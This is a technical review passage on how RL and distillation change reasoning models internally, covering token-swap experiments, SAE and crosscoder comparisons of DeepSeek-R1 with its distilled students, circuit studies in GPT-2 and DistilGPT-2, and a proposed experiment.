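Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured the effect on outputs. They had an RL model write answers to AIME problems, gave the same text to its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the two models' probabilities for every next token. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

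The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and about 0.69 when they have no likely tokens in common. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the RL model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.10.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a GRPO model trained under tighter constraints. It was highest on average near the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end. SFT on the same base model changed many more predictions throughout the answer. Cai and colleagues likewise found that the base model's most likely token differed from the trained model's much more often after SFT or distillation than after RL. After RL, the differing tokens were often words that open an answer, such as "Alright", or change its direction, such as "But"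 and "Wait".

To test whether the few changed predictions matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. One model wrote the answer, but the other chose the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. They capped the number of swaps and raised the cap step by step.

| RL model | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | AIME 2024 without swaps | With swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
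| SimpleRL | RL tokens into the base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into the RL model's answers | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into the base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into the RL model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. The base model's tokens that made the RL model's answers wrong mostly looked reasonable to a human reader.

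These results show that the base model can write over 90% of a successful answer, but it may still need a lot of help, since the RL model reads the whole text and determines both where to intervene and which tokens to use. The same caveat applies to the results from hybrid models that steer a small share of tokens.

Cai and colleagues gave the base model just the first 20 tokens of an answer from the model with only the strongest component, and it came close to the fully trained model's performance. An opening like "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" may switch the base model into a more careful style of working, much as an instruction to reason step by step does. That would explain why the opening helps so much on problems the base model can already solve in that style, while the AIME problems needed dozens or hundreds of swaps.

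### Why a small change can still create a new behaviour

RL seldom makes a token the most likely one if the base model gave it a very low probability. At positions with high divergence, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues describe RL as selecting among options the base model already had, though they note that the rare exceptions may be important.

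But the base model may give each of these choices a reasonable probability and still almost never make them all, as with the steps of a long solution. If it had a 50% chance of picking the RL model's token at each of 38 positions, it would pick all of them about four times in a trillion attempts. Its chance of solving the problem may be higher, because it can reach a right answer in other ways. Still, the calculation shows why looking at tokens one at a time can't rule out that RL taught the model a new procedure.

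The weights allow the same thing. Suppose the base model has a direction for low confidence that doesn't affect whether it writes "Wait". A rank-1 change that reads this direction and writes towards "Wait" would connect the two:

$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{x} = \sigma\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{low confidence}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{wait}}$$

If "Wait" has a logit of 1.9 and "So" has 2.0, adding 0.2 to "Wait" makes it the more likely token, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. Both directions existed before training, the change has rank one, and most predictions stay the same. Yet the model now reconsiders its work when it is unsure, which it didn't do before.

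A small or simple change therefore limits how much RL can have rebuilt, but doesn't show that the base model already had the behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to identify which inputs activate the strongest components and which later parts of the network use their outputs. The MLP layers in the middle and upper parts of the network are a good place to start, because Cai and colleagues found that the strongest components in these layers tracked accuracy most closely during training. When they added the components from only about a third of the matrices to the base model, the components that tracked accuracy best also raised it most.

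## Whether distilled students share their teacher's mechanisms

Findings about R1's distilled students apply to R1 only if the students work the way it does. Their training doesn't guarantee that, since they learned only from R1's text. Their design also differs from that of R1, which sends each token through only part of its network. The students, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, are dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

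### What a student could share with its teacher

Suppose R1 and a student both write "Wait" after a doubtful step. They share a written behaviour, whatever causes it. They also share a feature if both have a direction for low confidence that becomes active at the same places in the same text. To share a circuit, they would need corresponding components that detect low confidence and raise the probability of "Wait". A student could have the direction without using it to produce "Wait". It might instead write "Wait" whenever several sentences have passed since the last "Wait", and much of its writing would look the same.

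If the student and teacher share only their behaviour, the student should check its work and backtrack about as often as the teacher, but tests inside the networks should show no special resemblance. If they share features, the distilled student should have the teacher's features that its base model lacked. If they share circuits, removing the corresponding components from each model should cause the same errors on the same problems.

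### How far the written behaviour carries over

A student might copy its teacher's phrases without learning its way of reasoning. To test this, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had not been through RL, on correct solutions to logic puzzles written by the reasoning model DeepSeek Reasoner. The training text contained no mathematics. They then gave the student OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems, and used a classifier to label each passage of its answers with one of nine roles, such as calculating, checking or backtracking.

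| Average per answer on OlymMATH-Hard | Before | After SFT on puzzles | After further RL on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking passages | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Passages proposing something to test | Almost none | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking passages | Almost none | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Problems solved within 32 attempts | 16% | 23% | 29% |

Checking increased after SFT partly because answers grew longer, from an average of 2.8 passages to 19.6. But checking also grew as a share of all passages, from about 4% to 20%. On new puzzles, the student's mix of passages was broadly similar to the teacher's, so imitation seems to teach habits that a student can use on other subjects.

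RL then removed most of the backtracking while accuracy rose. When Maniparambil and colleagues added a reward for correct answers that were unlikely under the SFT model, the model kept more of the backtracking and solved 36% of the problems. A student can become better at mathematics while writing less like its teacher, so the similarity between their texts is a poor measure of how much the student has learned.

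*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) takes each sentence in a distilled model's answers to new questions and compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student before distillation assign to it. A sentence counts as the teacher's if the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the earlier student does. This comparison can show which model a sentence resembles, but not whether the distilled model produced it by the teacher's method.

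### What researchers have found inside R1

Researchers need to know something about the teacher's mechanisms before they can compare them with a student's. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full 671-billion-weight R1, one on general reasoning text and one on mathematics. The mathematics SAE, available as *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, has 28,672 features, of which up to 128 can be active at a token. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for backtracking and other reasoning behaviours. It also describes steering R1 with a feature for division when R1 was asked to multiply 1,024 by 2, and with a feature for answering quickly when it was asked about the meaning of life.

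Steering R1 had a useful effect only if it began after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in R1's training text that the model treats them as part of the prompt. In support, it found that tokens with unusually strong activations, which normally appear at the start of a response, appeared near the end of this opening. The students learned from text with the same openings, so they might also treat them as part of the prompt. A few steering runs on a small model would be enough to check this.

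As Goodfire steered some features more strongly, R1's answer first changed as intended, then unexpectedly went back to normal, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 detects the disturbance in its activations and corrects for it, much as it backtracks when an approach fails. A simpler possibility is that the components that read a feature stop responding when its value is far outside the usual range. Goodfire had not studied the effect systematically and did not run the same tests on DeepSeek-V3-Base, so we don't know whether reasoning training caused it.

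In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by contrast, strong steering with features that promote "wait" often produced "WaitWait". This could be a real difference between teacher and student, but the two research groups used different features and methods.

No published study seems to have compared R1's features directly with those of its distilled students, but the SAEs needed for a first attempt exist. *Llama Scope R1*, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, provides SAEs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Some were trained on OpenR1-Math, the dataset Goodfire used for its mathematics SAE for R1. Because the two groups trained their SAEs separately, researchers would have to match the features by checking which ones are active on the same words.

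### On-policy distillation with three teachers

The closest existing test compares smaller teachers and students during a different kind of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training then reduces the divergence between the student's probabilities $q$ and the teacher's probabilities $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_t q(t)\,\log\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}$$

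If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.19. Training then makes "So" more likely. As in RL, the student learns from its own text, but it gets feedback on each token instead of one reward per answer.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way with three teachers. One was JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, the same student after RL. Another was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger model distilled from R1. The third, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, is larger than the student and was trained with RL. Before this training, the student averaged 41.6% on two AIME exams and the AMC.

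| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score afterwards | Share of the gap closed | Features the teacher dominates | Common features whose use changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 60.5% | 56.6% | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 71.1% | 49.4% | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

The last two columns come from a crosscoder with 32,768 features, trained jointly on middle-layer activations from three models: the student before training, the student afterwards and the teacher. Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK, which avoids the penalty that can make shared features look new. A model "dominates" a feature if its direction for that feature accounts for more than half of the combined size of the three models' directions, after correcting for each network's width.

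### How the swap readout works

Like any crosscoder, this one gives each feature a single score for all its models, so the score doesn't show which model is using the feature. Giving the crosscoder only one student's activation and leaving the other student's input empty is an unreliable way to find out.

Suppose both students have an activation of 1, and the crosscoder multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −1. Together they contribute 3 − 1 = 2, the same as with weights of 1 and 1. The activations of the real students differ by only 7% to 12%, so training the crosscoder determines the sum of the two weights but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value. The first student's contribution alone could therefore be 3 or 1, depending on that starting value.

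Yu and colleagues' solution, the swap readout, puts the same student's activation in both places and keeps the teacher's activation in its own. With $\mathbf{h}_s$ for the student's activation and $\mathbf{h}_T$ for the teacher's, the scores before the sparsity step are

$$\mathbf{a}_s = (W_{\text{before}} + W_{\text{after}})\,\mathbf{h}_s + W_T\,\mathbf{h}_T + \mathbf{b}$$

In the example, this always gives 2. Researchers can now compute the scores on the same text with the student before and after its training. The teacher's part is identical both times, so any difference comes from the student. Researchers can also apply the method to versions of the student that weren't used to train the crosscoder.

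### What the student learned

Yu and colleagues applied the swap readout to about 3 million tokens of held-out text. With all three teachers, no feature that was active at least ten times in one version of the student was completely inactive in the other, and no feature was active mainly in the trained student. For more than 98% of the commonly used features, the number of tokens on which they were active changed by less than 20%.

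The student didn't acquire the features that the larger teachers dominated. Its share of them averaged 0.19 both before and after training, and its share of any one feature changed by no more than 0.015. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation changes how a student uses the features it already shares with its teacher but doesn't give it new ones.

The table weakens the second half of that conclusion. The student learned a lot only from the JustRL teacher, which had no features of its own to pass on, and learned much less from the two teachers that had such features. The examples of these features that Yu and colleagues show also have little to do with reasoning. They respond to film titles, religious texts, place names, dates of web posts and the formatting of formulas, and there is little reason to expect a student training on mathematics problems to acquire most of them.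 The experiment therefore doesn't show that a feature useful for reasoning would fail to transfer.

The first half is better supported, though "slight" changes in how often features are active can hide changes in where they are active. At an average token, 12% of the features active before or after training with the JustRL teacher were active in only one of the two versions. We would expect such shifts if the student had learned when to use its features.

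With the JustRL teacher, the clearest changes involved words that steer the reasoning. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, close to the teacher's 34% reduction. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often, compared with 52% in the teacher. One feature for "So" and "Therefore" was active 35% less often, but another for the same words was active 34% more often, so these figures don't mean that the student draws fewer conclusions. Features for steering words made up six (12%) of the 50 that changed most, but only 0.4% of all features. The teacher's and student's probabilities also differed about three times as much at these words as at the average token, so the training signal was stronger there.

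### Why a short period of imitation helps

Yu and colleagues also studied a student that had not learned from R1, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with GRPO as the teacher. In one version, they began with a warm-up, a short period of SFT on 704 correct answers written by the same teacher. On-policy distillation alone closed 30% of the gap between student and teacher, the warm-up alone closed 35%, and the two together closed 46%.

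The warm-up changed how often shared features were active, but the crosscoders found no new features in the student. There were 24 features strongly specific to the teacher before the warm-up and 25 after it. The warm-up moved the shared features' activity about half as far as on-policy distillation does along the same direction (a slope of 0.46). More than half of the warm-up's total effect was in other directions, mostly involving the conversation format, mathematical notation and the style of reasoning.

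To test whether these changes cause the improvement, Yu and colleagues added them to the activations of the student that had skipped the warm-up, without changing its weights. They also removed the changes from the student that had gone through the warm-up. As a control, they made changes with the features shuffled, so that each score adjusted the wrong feature's direction.

| Student | No intervention | With the warm-up's feature changes | With shuffled changes |
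|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation only | 18.6% | 21.3% (added) | 15.9% (added) |
| Warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 21.9% | 19.2% (removed) | 23.4% (removed) |

The gain and the loss are each 2.7 percentage points, which is most of the 3.3-point difference between the two students. The 95% intervals exclude zero but are wide, from 0.5 to 6.0 points for the gain and from 0.4 to 5.3 for the loss. The shuffled changes were also smaller than the real ones, at 4.5% of the activation's size compared with 6.2%.

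The intervention shows that adjusting existing features is enough to produce most of the benefit, but it can't show that the original student could have made these changes itself. At every token, Yu and colleagues ran the original and warmed-up students on the same text and used the difference between their features. The warmed-up student therefore determined which features to adjust and when, as the reasoning model does in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids.

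### Why this may not apply to R1's students

With the first three teachers, the student was already an R1-distilled model, so the results can't show how it first learned to backtrack and check its work. The Qwen3 experiment avoids this problem, but its teacher and student come from the same family, so they probably already shared most of their features.

All the crosscoders read a single middle layer, so they could miss new computation elsewhere. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distillation seems to have added computation to MLP layers throughout the network. The crosscoders also leave about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the students' activations unexplained, and that part may include features that matter in only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this risk with artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts,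 102 of them present in only one model. Crosscoders learned those 102 later than the shared ones. Reserving some features for each model helped recover more of the 102 but also produced more false positives.

Yu and colleagues' results conflict with *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, where SFT on a stronger model's solutions seemed to add many features. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the text, because their warm-up used the same teacher as the later training. Other differences between the studies could also explain the conflict. The earlier study trained all the weights on solutions to 47,000 problems, while the warm-up trained LoRA adapters on solutions to 704. The earlier study's crosscoders also used the sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK.

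DeepSeek's distillation resembles that earlier study more than it resembles the warm-up, because it used far more text, from a much larger teacher of a different model family. If the amount of training or the difference between teacher and student determines whether new features appear, we should expect to find them in R1's students.

### Circuits in small teachers and students

Researchers have compared complete circuits only in much smaller models and on simpler tasks. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the 12-layer GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student trained to match GPT-2's probabilities for every next token. Both models can continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, such as 1, 2, 3, 4. Haskins and Adams removed particular attention heads and measured how much each model's preference for the correct next number over the last one given fell. The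 table shows the results.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds similar items earlier in the text | −28% | No such head |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Carries numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Attends to the last number to work out the next | −35% | −78% |

The student does the task with fewer parts than GPT-2 and depends more on each one. One of its MLP layers does work that GPT-2 divides between two layers. The student has no counterpart to a GPT-2 layer that slightly favoured repeating the last number, and in this case that layer's absence helps.

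DistilGPT-2 probably inherited its heads in the last three pairs from GPT-2, because it started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer and the heads in each pair have the same number: head 4 in GPT-2's layer 4 corresponds to head 4 in the student's layer 2, head 11 in layer 7 to head 11 in layer 3, and head 1 in layer 9 to head 1 in layer 4. These results therefore may not show that a student can learn its teacher's circuit from outputs. R1's students inherited no weights from R1, so they could not have acquired its heads by copying.

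The same caution applies to *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), which tested the same two models on other tasks. In one, the models had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 did this 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. GPT-2 uses a head in layer 9 to compare the years, and that head's attention patterns correlate at 0.945 with those of a head in the student's layer 4. The paper describes this as the student moving the mechanism to an earlier layer, but both are again head 1 in their layer, so copying is a simpler explanation.

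The other task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the right name. GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, worse than guessing between the two names. GPT-2 has heads that copy the correct name, and none of DistilGPT-2's heads performed that function. So even a student that started with half of its teacher's layers and trained on the teacher's full output probabilities could lose a whole circuit.

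Similar outputs are not a reliable sign of similar circuits, according to Haskins and Adams. They match each teacher component to the most similar student component and score how well the two models agree:

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of matched pairs, $S$ is the similarity of the components' activations, and $I$ is a component's importance, meaning how much the model depends on it, from 0 to 1. A pair with similarity 0.9 and importance 0.8 in the teacher and 0.5 in the student contributes $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. On series of number words, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.94 although their preferences for the right word differed by 5.5 logits. BERT, which reads text in both directions, and its student DistilBERT scored lower, at 0.84, although their preferences differed by only 0.7 logits.

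The two models in the BERT comparison had similar outputs because neither could do the task, and on average both preferred the wrong word. This makes the BERT result less striking. The score also has no clear zero point. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 on the numeral task, even though neither was distilled from the other.

### Training a student to copy a circuit

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) found that giving a student a direct incentive to copy its teacher's circuits makes a large difference, which suggests that learning from outputs alone does not normally transfer them. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the task was to remember what is in which box after reading sentences such as "The keys are in Box C, the phone is in Box A". Earlier work had found the attention heads that Llama models use for this.

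They paired student heads with teacher heads whose removal had a similar effect on accuracy. To compare a pair, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each head, one makes a table of how similar its outputs are for every two prompts, and adjusts the table so that its rows and columns average zero. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

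Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which prompts produce similar activations in each head, so the heads can come from networks of different sizes. Circuit distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers and rewards a high CKA for the paired heads. The table gives the internal results for the student with 1 billion weights.

| Measure | Before | Teacher's answers only | Answers and paired heads |
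|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between the heads' importance in teacher and student | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on answers alone raised this student's accuracy from 68% to 73% when Wadhwa and colleagues trained only the circuit's heads, and to 75% when they trained the whole model. The student therefore improved with little change in how closely its heads matched the teacher's. Training it to copy the paired heads raised its accuracy to 77%. In a 3-billion-weight student, pairing heads at random lowered accuracy from 72% to 63%, so the benefit depends on which heads the student copies.

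CKA rose partly because it was part of the training objective. The attention and importance measures were not, so they are better evidence that the student's heads took on the roles of the teacher's heads. The low similarity after ordinary training is harder to interpret because two heads can have similar effects on accuracy while doing different jobs. Some heads may therefore have been mismatched when they were paired.

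A student trained on one-word answers can learn to produce them by any method that works. R1's text includes intermediate steps, and a student that reproduces them follows the same written stages, although it can still compute each next word differently. Training on a long chain of thought may therefore make the student's overall procedure more like the teacher's without making their circuits match.

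In one small experiment, distillation made a student's attention modestly more similar to its teacher's. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning text from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and compared which sentences the two models attended to most when reading the same 128 chains of thought. All four measures of agreement rose after distillation, by 0.04 to 0.08, and the highest went from 0.70 to 0.78. Much of the agreement existed before distillation. The two models may also use a sentence differently even when both attend to it.

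### An experiment on R1 and a student

A useful first step would be to run Goodfire's and OpenMOSS's SAEs on the same mathematics text and match features that are active on the same words. But a match could come from pretraining or from both models having learned to solve similar problems. To find out what the student got from R1, researchers could train two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on solutions to the same problems, one on solutions written by the released version of R1 and the other on solutions by an unrelated reasoning model of similar ability. They should also include the original Llama model and DeepSeek-V3-Base to see which features the student and teacher had before reasoning training.

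Researchers would run all five models on the same text and compare them at several layers, using a crosscoder with reserved features. Jiralerspong and Bricken have shown that this can work for models with different designs and vocabularies. They compared R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later distilled model, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but did not compare it with R1. They also translated a steering vector for flattery from a Llama model into a Qwen model, where it had much the same effect. Researchers could translate R1's direction for backtracking into both students and test it there, with translated random directions as a control.

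To test whether the models share a circuit, researchers would have to find the components that turn this direction into a change of plan in R1 and in the student. They could then remove those components from each model at the same points in the same unfinished solutions. If the models share the circuit, the same changes of plan should disappear, and removing random components of similar size should not have this effect.

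If imitation passes on R1's mechanisms, the student trained on R1's text should resemble R1 more than the other student does. If both students resemble R1 equally, the similarity must come from something else, such as pretraining or the problems themselves. And if the first student writes like R1, but removing components eliminates different changes of plan in the student than in R1, the student has learned R1's behaviour with a different circuit. Most of the compute would go to running and ablating R1.
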